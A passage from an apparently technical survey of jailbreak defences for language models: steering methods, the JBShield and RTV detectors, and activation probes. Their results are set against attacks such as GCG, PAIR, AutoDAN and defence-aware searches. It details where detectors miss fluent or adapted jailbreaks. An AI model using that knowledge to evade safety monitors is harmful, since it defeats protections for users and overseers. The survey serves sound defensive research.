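| Circuit breakers | 84.4 | 84.8 | 23.7 | 18 | 48 |
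| AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 46 | 84 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 20.6 | 97.2 | 50.0 | 67 | 96 |
| Circuit breakers | 86.6 | 72.8 | 24.0 | 22 | 17 |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 48.1 | 65 | 95 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 24.7 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 44 | 79 |
| Circuit breakers | 70.1 | 81.6 | 40.4 | 39 | 73 |
| AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 48.5 | 43 | 79 |

AlphaSteer blocked almost as many attacks as the constant vector but caused hardly any of the same damage. XSTest compliance fell by at most 2.8 points, and the mathematics scores barely changed. Its weakest result was against cipher attacks on Llama, where it blocked 63%. Raising the steering strength blocked more attacks while the scores on harmless tasks stayed level.

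The circuit-breaker rows are less reliable. Simko and colleagues found no loss on GSM8K in the public circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B, but here the score falls from 81% to 48% on Llama and from 96% to 17% on Qwen. These drops suggest that the training run went poorly and that the rows don't measure the method fairly.

These results also don't show whether AlphaSteer works better than AdaSteer. The two papers share three authors and use the same three models, but their baseline results differ widely. Undefended Qwen blocked 92% of attacks that used AIM, a hand-written template, in the AdaSteer paper and 25% in the AlphaSteer paper. Surgical blocked 40.0% of attacks on Qwen in the AdaSteer paper and 80.3% in the AlphaSteer paper.

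Sheng and colleagues say that AlphaSteer's effect on large reasoning models is unknown. Their attacks also did not take the steering into account.

### Learning to steer against simulated jailbreaks

The two-dimensional example suggests that AlphaSteer will work poorly against jailbreaks unlike those in its training data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Mistral-7B in *Steering Beyond the Support*. They trained AlphaSteer on different sets of attacks and measured the average StrongREJECT score, where lower is better. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite requests, and GPTFuzz produces variations on jailbreak templates.

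| Attacks used to train AlphaSteer | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 |
| GCG | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Training on GCG alone gave some protection against the other attacks, but adding two more attack families hardly improved that protection. The scores became low only when the training data included the attacks used in the test. Chen and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so an independent test would be useful, but the pattern fits how AlphaSteer works.

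#### A steering field

Their method trains without any jailbreak prompts. A small neural network reads an activation $h$ and outputs one number, $f(h)$, which training makes high where the model refuses and lower elsewhere. Steering moves the activation uphill in several small steps:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \eta\,\nabla f(h_k)$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ gives the direction of steepest ascent at each point, and $\eta$ is the step size. Because the gradient's direction can vary between regions, one network can apply many corrections, whereas AlphaSteer's regression always aims for the same refusal vector.

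Training alternates between two tasks. The first creates simulated jailbreaks. It starts from activations on harmful requests that the model refuses and adds vectors found by a search much like the one in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, favouring those that the current field corrects poorly. Here the simulated jailbreaks train a steering network, and the model's own weights stay unchanged. The second task updates the network by minimising

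$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{refusal}}[f] + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 - \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$$

The first two terms raise $f$ at refusals and lower it at all other activations. The third flattens $f$ around harmless activations so that steering barely moves them. The last makes $f$ steep around simulated jailbreaks. A further penalty discourages gradients longer than 1, so training cannot satisfy the last term by making $f$ ever steeper.

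Chen and colleagues compared the field with AlphaSteer trained on attack examples. The attack scores average six kinds of jailbreak on HarmBench requests.

| Model | Attack score: undefended | AlphaSteer | Learned field | OR-Bench refusals: undefended (%) | AlphaSteer (%) | Learned field (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.9 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 24.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 25.6 | 20.7 |
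| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 25.5 | 23.3 |

The two methods were equally robust on Qwen and differed only slightly on the other models, but the field has the advantage of not requiring jailbreak examples. It also did little harm to general ability, lowering GSM8K scores by 0.4 to 4 points.

Over-refusal is the main weakness of both methods. AlphaSteer barely affected compliance on XSTest in its original paper, but in this comparison it refused about a quarter of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. These prompts resemble harmful requests, so their activations may extend outside the region that AlphaSteer's training protected. The learned field refused fewer, but it had been trained on 500 other OR-Bench prompts. Refusal rates on OR-Bench also vary widely between studies. A LAT version of Mistral-7B refused 32.3% of the prompts in this comparison and 4.7% in *Target-Free Latent Safety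 Alignment*.

#### Two tests with an informed attacker

Chen and colleagues also tested the steered Mistral-7B against two attackers who used GCG suffixes tuned to the defence. Both had full access to the steered model, and the second also used the steering network to guide the search.

| Attack on Mistral-7B | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| GCG, undefended model | 63.3 |
| GCG, not tuned to the defence | 7.1 |
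| GCG, tuned with steering on | 12.6 |
| GCG, also using the steering network | 15.5 |

The attack scored roughly twice as high when the attacker knew about the defence, but still far below its score on the undefended model. This is encouraging, since few steering defences have been tested against such an attacker, but the result covers only one model and one type of attack. The search also ended further from its goal than it had on the undefended model, so the attacker may have needed a larger search budget or a better search method. Using a language model to rewrite prompts in response to refusals would test the defence differently.

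### Steering only when a detector fires

Another way to protect harmless requests is to leave them unsteered. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, apply a linear probe once to the prompt to estimate the probability that it is harmful. If the probability exceeds a threshold, they add a fixed refusal vector for the whole answer. Otherwise the model runs normally. CAST also works this way, and so does JBShield, which adjusts the activations of prompts it flags.

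Their main purpose was to find out whether refusal works the same way in models that do not rely on attention. Their main comparison of the defence covered five models:

- Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information from earlier tokens in a running state
- Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are transformers
- RWKV-6, a recurrent model
- Zamba2-7B, a hybrid that combines state-space layers with attention

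The main attack was prefix injection, which needs only a prompt and is meant to control how the model's answer begins. The table shows its success rate, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

| Model | Prompts | Undefended (%) | Gated steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 200 | 98.0 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 98.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| RWKV-6 | 40 | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| Zamba2-7B, attention output | 100 | 31.7 | 0.0 |
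| Zamba2-7B, state-space output | 100 | 31.7 | 5.0 |

The combined rate on Falcon-Mamba over three runs with different random seeds was 3.3% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 5.1%). The result for RWKV-6 is much less certain because it comes from only 40 prompts, and the confidence intervals before and after steering overlap.

Other attacks were harder to stop. On Falcon-Mamba, steering cut the success rate of role-play prompts from 81.5% to 30.0% and that of fictional framing from 87.0% to 16.5%. The steered model often began its role-play answers with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful content anyway. On Mistral, steering raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%. Adding a second vector that suppressed the fictional persona cut the role-play rate on Falcon-Mamba to 17.5%, but this failed on RWKV-6 and Zamba2.

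#### Where the vector comes from

Bosco and Srinivasan argue that developers should compute the refusal vector from a block's output before the model adds that output to the residual stream. They tested this by comparing the effects of adding vectors of equal size. On Falcon-Mamba, a vector computed from the block output reduced attack success to 6.0%, whether they added it to the block output or to the residual stream. A vector computed from the residual stream left the rate at 100%, mostly because it made the answers repetitive, and the judge classified the repetitive text as harmful.

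Vectors from the residual stream can still work. In a test of 40 prompts on Llama, adding one at 5% of the activation's length cut attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% and kept every answer coherent. At 15%, none of the answers were coherent. Such a vector seems to have a narrower range of usable strengths, so a developer has to calibrate it more carefully.

#### The steering adds nothing to the detector

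The gate prevented most needless refusals. With steering applied to every prompt, Falcon-Mamba refused 86.0% of harmless XSTest prompts. With the gate, it refused 12.0%, the same as the undefended model. However, the detector had been trained on prompts of this kind. On a harder set from OR-Bench, refusals rose from 32.5% to 46.3%.

Bosco and Srinivasan also compared the gate with a much simpler defence, which returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector flags a request. Both stopped every attack in that comparison, and the simpler one refused 47.5% of the OR-Bench prompts, almost the same share as the gate. The steered model refused 94% of the harmless requests that the detector flagged by mistake, so steering rarely corrected the detector's mistakes. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore present the gate as evidence about how refusal works and not as a better defence.

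An attacker must evade the detector to get past the gate. With suffixes optimised against the gated Falcon-Mamba, the detector caught all 100 prompts and attack success was 1.0%. The same approach raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3% on a transformer. On RWKV-6, a well-known jailbreak template evaded the detector every time without any optimisation. On Zamba2, the detector at the state-space output flagged every harmless prompt inside a jailbreak template, even after training on such examples, so the last row of the table does not describe a usable defence.

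### Why some models are easier to steer

Steering can only strengthen a tendency to refuse that the model already has. For example, Bosco and Srinivasan could detect harmful requests almost perfectly from the activations of Codestral-Mamba, a code model with little safety training, but steering did not make it refuse at any strength that kept its output coherent.

The way developers train refusals also matters. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, a study from September, took base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each to refuse in three ways:

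- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, in which each answer starts with an explanation of why the request is safe or harmful
- ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that trains on pairs of better and worse answers

They then added a constant refusal vector and measured accuracy on 200 MMLU questions. The results for Llama show how quickly general ability disappeared.

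| Steering strength | Supervised (%) | With reasoning (%) | ORPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5 | 31.5 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The version trained with reasoning lost 7 points at a strength of 5, while the other two lost 19 and 17. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 25%, so scores near zero mean the model had largely stopped giving usable answers.

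Nguyen and colleagues link these differences to where refusal develops inside the network. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal from supervised training and ORPO peaked in the middle layers, whereas the signal from reasoning grew gradually. The refusal directions from supervised training and ORPO were also closer to each other than to the one from reasoning. A vector computed for one version of a model may therefore work poorly on another, even when both come from the same base model.

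Steering worked better at the layers with the strongest refusal signal than at the layers where swapping activations between prompts had the most effect on refusal. On the reasoning version of Gemma, steering the first group lowered jailbreak success by 18.8 points, and steering the second lowered it by 5.8. For supervised Qwen, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. However, steering the first group also destroyed Qwen's performance on MMLU, while Gemma's stayed almost unchanged.

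Their explanation is that refusal and factual knowledge share some components in Llama and are more separate in Gemma. This is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from the damage that steering caused. The same steering strength may also change one model's activations proportionally more than another's.

The official chat models showed the opposite pattern. When Sheng and colleagues added their constant vector, Llama-3.1-8B still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems and Gemma-2-9B solved none. Some of Gemma's failures may have been refusals rather than lost ability, but the contrast shows that a model's family does not predict how well it tolerates steering. A developer would have to test each finished model, and test it again after any further training.

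Gemma trained with ORPO refused too often. Steering it away from refusal reduced needless refusals on XSTest from 31.2% to 20.4% and only marginally increased jailbreak success.

### Control of the weights

All these methods run alongside the model, so anyone who controls the weights can switch them off. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore assume that the attacker cannot change the weights or the detector. A developer who releases a model's weights can publish the steering code with them, but cannot make others use it.

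## Detecting jailbreaks from refusal-direction activity: JBShield and Representation Trajectory Verification

Gated steering did hardly better than blocking the prompts its detector flagged, so much depends on the detector. JBShield, a 2025 defence, looks for two signals that should appear together only in jailbreaks. Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), developed in 2026 by researchers who had already broken JBShield, checks whether a prompt's refusal signal follows a normal pattern across several layers and tokens.

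### JBShield's two concepts

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a jailbroken model still has an internal signal that a request is harmful, but that the jailbreak adds a second signal that pushes the model to comply. The paper calls the first signal the toxic concept and the second the jailbreak concept, and represents each as a direction in activation space. The first claim fits the finding in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the harmfulness signal often survives a jailbreak.

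To find the toxic direction, JBShield randomly pairs 30 harmful prompts with 30 harmless ones. For each pair, it subtracts the harmless prompt's last-token activation from the harmful prompt's. The differences form the rows of a matrix, and the toxic direction $v_t$ is its top singular vector, the direction that accounts for more of the differences than any other. It is therefore closely related to the refusal direction, which is the average of such differences. The jailbreak direction $v_j$ comes from the same calculation with 30 jailbreak prompts and 30 plain harmful ones. Each direction is calculated at the layer where its two groups of activations are least alike.

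Zhang and colleagues interpreted the directions by looking up which words in the model's vocabulary they match. In Mistral-7B, the toxic direction matched words such as "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak direction matched "sure" and "yes" for PAIR, and "character" and "persona" for AutoDAN. The evidence that models recognise the harm inside a jailbreak is less consistent. When they computed a toxic direction from jailbreaks instead of plain requests, it matched warning words for GCG and PAIR but not for every attack.

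JBShield gives each new prompt two scores:

$$s_t = \cos(h - \mu_{\text{harmless}},\, v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(h - \mu_{\text{harmful}},\, v_j)$$

Here $h$ is the prompt's activation at the relevant layer, and each $\mu$ is an average over the calibration prompts. JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds, which are set where they best separate the calibration groups. A plain harmful request, which the model can refuse without help, should raise only the toxic score, and a harmless role-play should raise only the jailbreak score, so JBShield should flag neither.

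For a flagged prompt, the mitigation stage strengthens the toxic concept at one layer and weakens the jailbreak concept at the other:

$$h' = h + \delta_t v_t, \qquad h' = h - \delta_j v_j$$

The strength $\delta_t$ is the gap between the average projections of harmful and harmless prompts onto $v_t$, and $\delta_j$ is the corresponding gap between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful requests averaged 7 along the refusal direction and harmless ones averaged 1. If the toxic direction matched the refusal direction, mitigation would add 6, raising the projection of a jailbreak that had cut it to 2 up to 8, while restoration would return it to 7.

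JBShield needs examples of each attack family because every family has its own jailbreak direction. Derya and Sunar point out that the defender must also know which family a new prompt belongs to. Running the detectors for all known families at once would avoid that problem, but their false alarms would add up. The directions carry over between families to some extent, since on Mistral-7B a detector calibrated on one family usually caught more than 84% of the jailbreaks from another.

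### How well JBShield works

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on nine attacks and five models: Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They report an average accuracy of 95% and an average F1 score of 0.94. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed jailbreaks and false alarms. The lowest accuracy was 77%, for PAIR on Llama-3-8B.

This "accuracy" seems to be the share of jailbreaks caught. The test used equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged nothing would be right half the time, yet several rival detectors score 0%. On this reading, the two scores also imply a false positive rate. If $D$ is the share of jailbreaks caught and $F$ the false positive rate, then

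$$F_1 = \frac{2D}{1 + D + F}, \qquad F = \frac{2D}{F_1} - D - 1$$

For most combinations of model and attack, the implied rate is below 10%. It is about 23% (2 × 0.82 / 0.80 − 0.82 − 1) for Mistral-7B under DrAttack, which disguises a request by breaking it up. These figures are rough because the published scores are rounded. They are also based on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, which should be easy to recognise as harmless.

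Harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks are harder for JBShield to classify. Zhang and colleagues took 850 AutoDAN prompts and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one. JBShield wrongly flagged 3% to 9% of them on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, but 81% on both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. On those two models, the toxic score seems to depend on the jailbreak text around the request as well as the request itself, so someone who uses an elaborate role-play prompt for an innocent purpose would often trigger the defence.

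Mitigation reduced the average success rate of the nine attacks from 61% to less than 3%. Leaving out either of the two adjustments raised it to 12% or 13%. Mistral-7B remained the weakest model, with GCG still succeeding on 36% of requests and human templates on 24%. MMLU scores changed by less than 2%.

The original paper also includes three attacks adapted to the defence, with 50 prompts per attack on each model. None of them succeeded on Llama-3-8B. The highest success rate was 18%, for an adapted version of AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B. The text gives that attack's average across the models as 0.4%, but the individual results average 3.6%.

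In 2026, Derya and Sunar tested JBShield on Llama-3-8B using a defence-aware attack with full access and up to 600 search steps per request. The attack's success rate was up to 53.4% against the detector and up to 30.7% against the full system. These rates cover only the 88 of 100 requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt, so the attack succeeded on 47 and 27 of the 100 requests, respectively. After JBShield was recalibrated with 10 to 50 examples per group, success against the detector still ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. Part of the weakness is the detection rule, because a prompt escapes if either score stays below its threshold.

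The 30.7% also depends on how the mitigation stage works. According to Zhang and colleagues, it acts only on prompts the detector has flagged. Derya and Sunar describe each adjustment as having its own trigger, so a prompt that evades the detector can still receive an adjustment. Under Zhang and colleagues' description, that prompt would get no mitigation, and the full system would do no better than the detector alone against this attack.

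JBShield also does worse on jailbreaks that are fluent and varied. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on PAIR prompts and on a larger set in which GPT-4.1 had rewritten such prompts with new goals and framings. On the PAIR prompts, JBShield's accuracy was 77% for Llama-3-8B and 91% for Vicuna-7B, the same as in the original JBShield paper. On the larger set, it was 75% for Llama-3-8B but only 60% for Vicuna-7B, and it ranged from 59% to 75% across eight models. Farzam and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, but because their PAIR results match the original paper's, it is less likely that they set JBShield up badly.

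### Representation Trajectory Verification

JBShield reads one token at one layer for each concept. RTV reads five tokens at three layers and makes a single decision from all fifteen readings. RTV needs harmless and plain harmful prompts, but no jailbreak examples.

Derya and Sunar used 100 of each to compute a refusal direction $r_l$ at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B. When they ablated the direction from one layer after another, refusal suffered most at layers 17 to 22, which is why they included layer 18. Layer 32 is the model's last, and layer 25 lies between them. For each prompt $x$, RTV takes the last five tokens and calculates

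$$F_{l,p}(x) = \cos\big(r_l,\ h_l^{(p)}(x)\big)$$

where $h_l^{(p)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token $p$. The result is a list of fifteen cosines, which they call a fingerprint. Harmless prompts form one cluster of fingerprints and plain harmful prompts another. RTV flags a prompt if its fingerprint is too far from both clusters. It therefore lets plain harmful requests through and relies on the model to refuse them.

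#### Measuring distance with the Mahalanobis formula

Ordinary distance is a poor measure of how unusual a fingerprint is, because some of the fifteen values vary more than others and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. For a fingerprint $f$ and a cluster with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the values vary and how closely they move together, it is

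$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

Suppose a fingerprint had only two values, the cosines at two layers. In the harmless cluster, let each value average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let the correlation between them be 0.8. The table compares two prompts.

| Cosines at the two layers | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.14 | 1.05 |
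| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.14 | 3.16 |

Every value in the table is one standard deviation from its average, so neither prompt would look odd at a single layer. But harmless prompts with a high value at one layer tend to have a high value at the other too. The combination in the second row is therefore rare, and its Mahalanobis distance is three times that of the first row.

RTV calculates the distance $d_+$ to the harmless cluster and $d_-$ to the harmful one, keeps the smaller, and flags the prompt if

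$$\min(d_+,\, d_-) > T$$

The threshold $T$ is the 95th percentile of the scores of legitimate prompts, which here include plain harmful ones. This sets the false positive rate at about 5%.

The covariance matrix of the fifteen values has 120 separate entries, but each cluster supplies only 100 prompts for estimating them. Derya and Sunar therefore use Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which stabilises the estimate by blending it with a simpler matrix. With 20 or more prompts per cluster, RTV caught at least 97% of the prompts tuned to beat JBShield, but with 10 it caught only 79.3%.

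The same distance also works as a signal after the model has started to answer. *TrajGuard* (2026) measures token by token how far the activations have moved from a harmless reference.

### Why the attacker faces a conflict

To evade RTV, an attacker must suppress refusal while still producing a normal fingerprint. Derya and Sunar argue that these aims conflict at layer 18, but their definition of the refusal direction doesn't match their plots. They define it in the usual way, as harmful minus harmless, which should give harmful prompts higher cosines. In their plots, harmless prompts have mostly positive cosines and harmful prompts have negative ones, so the plotted direction is probably reversed.

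Reversing a direction does not affect the detector, because it changes the sign of every cosine at that layer, for the clusters and new prompts alike, and leaves the distances unchanged. But it makes the explanation less convincing. Harmless prompts have a weak refusal signal, so suppressing the signal at layer 18 should move a harmful prompt towards the harmless cluster, as the attacker wants.

A more convincing conflict arises between layers. The attacker cannot remove the harmful request, because the model has to answer it, and later layers can rebuild the signal of harm from the text. The prompts that evaded JBShield show this pattern. They lay between the harmful and harmless clusters at layer 18 but had moved towards the harmful one by layer 32. Plain harmful and harmless prompts stayed on their own sides throughout.

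An attacker therefore cannot easily produce a normal fingerprint. If the fingerprint resembles that of a plain harmful request, the model will normally refuse. To match a harmless request, the attacker must weaken the signal by the right amount at all three layers and all five tokens, in a combination that harmless prompts produce. This is more demanding than suppressing refusal, which only requires the signal to be weak enough for the model to comply.

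### Results for RTV

At a 5% false positive rate, RTV caught all 164 prompts that had been tuned to beat JBShield. At 1%, it caught 133 (81.1%). The 1% result is fragile because the test contained only 200 legitimate prompts, so two of them determine the threshold.

The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because these prompts were adapted to attack JBShield, not RTV, and Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying how such prompts behave. Reading several layers made little difference here. The detector caught 97.6% of the prompts with layer 18 alone and 99.4% with layers 18 and 32.

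The researchers used 50 prompts for each standard attack. The JBShield figures match those in its original paper, so the two detectors were probably not tested on the same prompts. SAA combines a hand-written template with an optimised suffix, and Puzzler uses prompts that imply the request without stating it.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | JBShield caught (%) | RTV caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human templates | 91 | 96 |
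| GCG | 98 | 88 |
| SAA | 100 | 100 |
| AutoDAN | 97 | 72 |
| PAIR | 77 | 58 |
| DrAttack | 97 | 100 |
| Puzzler | 99 | 100 |
| Translation into Zulu | 99 | 100 |
| Base64 encoding | 97 | 100 |

RTV did best on prompts that look strange, such as encoded or translated text, and worst on PAIR's fluent prompts. Derya and Sunar explain that PAIR prompts produce fingerprints close to those of harmless requests. This is a serious gap for a hosted model, because PAIR typically needs only about 20 queries. The 58% detection rate on PAIR prompts is based on 50 prompts, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 44% to 71%. The rate may also make RTV look worse than it is, since the model may have refused some of the prompts that RTV missed.

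#### An attacker with full knowledge of RTV

Derya and Sunar also tested two attacks designed against RTV. The attacker had the model's weights, the definition of the fingerprint, the calibration statistics and the threshold, and could take up to 600 search steps per request. The better attack succeeded on 7% of requests and averaged about 515 steps per request, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. The other succeeded on 4%.

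The attacker could make the model comply about 95% of the time, so RTV, rather than the model's refusals, stopped most of the attempts. The successful attempts took 181 steps on average, while most of the others ran until the limit. Running the same search for longer might therefore add few successes, but a better search could add more. The extra computation gives little protection in itself, since anyone who can run such an attack can run 515 steps.

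The 7% success rate is uncertain because it represents about seven successes in 100 requests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 14%. The printed formula for the attack also does not match the attack's stated aim. If the software followed the formula, the attack was weaker than intended and the true success rate could be higher. Optimised inputs have defeated other detectors that read activations, including some that use the Mahalanobis distance, so a low rate from one pair of attacks by the defence's own designers needs confirmation.

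No outside group appears to have tested RTV yet, and all the experiments used Llama-3-8B. A developer would have to choose new layers for a model of a different depth, and nobody has shown that the clusters would separate as well in such a model.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. It presents a related detector that follows a prompt through every layer and records how closely it resembles known harmless prompts at each one. The paper compares this method with HiddenDetect, which condenses a prompt's similarity to a refusal vector into one overall score. Attackers with full knowledge of the detector both jailbroke the model and evaded HiddenDetect in 78% of attempts on Llama-2-7B and 90% on Vicuna-7B, compared with 17% and 13% against the new method. Tracking a prompt across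 layers seems to make evasion harder, although here too the same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks on it.

#### False positives

With the overall rate set at 5%, RTV flagged 7 of 100 harmless test prompts and 3 of 100 plain harmful ones. The 7% is the relevant figure for ordinary users, because the model should refuse plain harmful requests anyway. With so few prompts, the true rate for harmless prompts could be from about 3% to 14%.

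The harmless prompts were again Alpaca instructions, so the test shows little about how RTV handles requests that are innocent but sound alarming. Such a request might fall between the two clusters, which is where RTV looks for jailbreaks. Other detectors' false-alarm rates on these requests vary widely. In the comparison that included HiddenDetect, each detector flagged about 5% of ordinary prompts. On OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but sound alarming, HiddenDetect flagged 6%, while HSF, a small classifier that reads the model's last layer, flagged 32%. The method that tracks prompts through every layer flagged 2%, but a quarter of its harmless reference prompts were of this kind. RTV's harmless cluster contains only ordinary instructions. Adding alarming-sounding ones might reduce its false alarms, but it would also widen the cluster and could make jailbreaks harder to detect.

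## Activation probes in deployed systems

JBShield and RTV detect a jailbreak by its effect on signals tied to refusal. A developer can instead train an activation probe to recognise harmful content. Such a probe does not have to rely on the refusal direction, so it can still work after a jailbreak has suppressed refusal. It can also read both the prompt and the model's answer, which gives it more than one chance to detect an attack. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described probes of this kind in January 2026, built to protect their commercial models.

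### Signs of harm in the answer

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, on the prompt's harmfulness signal. It performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. But it missed many persuasion attacks, where a detector that reads only the prompt may have little evidence of harm to use.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for the same signal while the model was writing. They obtained harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B by ablating its refusal direction, averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer, and subtracted the average for harmless answers:

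$$v_{\text{answer}} = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

They then measured successful jailbreaks of three kinds, first on the prompt and then along this new direction during the answer.

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal on the prompt | Refusal signal on the prompt | Harmfulness signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
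| Fictional persona | High | Low | Similar to other harmful answers |
| PAIR | Low | High | Similar to other harmful answers |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Weaker, but distinct from harmless answers |

The PAIR prompts worked even though the refusal signal was high, which is another reason not to rely on that signal alone. The persona prompts looked harmful before the model began to write, but the PAIR and CodeAttack prompts became easier to recognise only after it started to answer.

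Detection would be harder in a live system than the comparison suggests. Chua and colleagues measured each kind of answer at the token where its signal peaked, but a live system has no way to identify that token in advance. Using the highest score anywhere in an answer would also pick up the highest scores in harmless answers. The choice of layer matters too, since the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular at layer 27 but overlapped heavily at layer 12. The signal may also fade in long conversations, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found with multi-turn jailbreaks.

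### Types of probe

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds the results together with a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logit is the total $z = w^{\top}h + b$. It is positive when the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 50%. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system flags anything that scores above it.

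A mean-difference probe sets $w$ to the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one, the same calculation that gives the refusal direction. The probe needs few examples and no training, but it ignores how much the activations vary within each group. Logistic regression adjusts $w$ and $b$ to maximise the probability of the correct labels, so it can give less weight to noisy features.

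Suppose harmless activations average (0, 0), harmful ones average (2, 2), and both groups are normally distributed. In each group, the two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second coordinate is then a much better guide to harm, but the difference between the means weights both equally.

| Probe | Weights | Distance between groups (standard deviations) | Inputs misclassified (%) |
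|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2, 2) | 1.9 | 17 |
| Logistic regression, with ample data | (0.5, 8) | 4.1 | 2 |

A small neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), can also learn curved boundaries. With one hidden layer, its logit is

$$z = w^{\top}\,\text{ReLU}(Ah + c) + b$$

where $A$ and $c$ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP can flag two separate regions of harmful activations that have a harmless region between them, which no linear probe can do. It also has more parameters to fit, and so more ways to learn accidental features of its training data.

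### The first harmfulness probes

In 2024, Zou and colleagues compared linear and MLP probes with their own method, representation rerouting. They trained the probes on the same harmful and harmless text, using the activations at each token of the answers. The probes used the final layer of Llama-3-8B and the 16th layer of Mistral-7B. If a probe flagged any token, the system stopped the answer and showed a refusal message.

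For a fair comparison, the researchers set the thresholds so that the probes refused about as many harmless WildChat requests as the rerouted models did. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | Undefended | Linear probe | MLP probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B: WildChat refusals** | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| No attack, success | 12.4 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Human templates, success | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
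| TAP-Transfer, success | 17.4 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| GCG, success | 44.5 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| Manipulated input embeddings, success | 80.4 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Average success | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| **Mistral-7B: WildChat refusals** | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Average success | 80.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

Both probes stopped most attacks, and the MLP probe did better than the linear probe against every one. Rerouting had the lowest average on both models, although the MLP probe beat it on Mistral against human templates and manipulated embeddings.

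The attackers did not know about the probes, so they did not try to evade them. This made the test easier for the probes than for rerouting, which changes the model that GCG and the embedding attack work against. On Llama, the probes also refused about 20 more of the 500 harmless requests than the undefended model did, which is far too many for a commercial service with millions of users.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

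Anthropic uses separate language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, to detect conversations that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers could get past this version with answers that looked innocent unless read alongside the prompt. Disguising the content made the model less capable. One such attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%.

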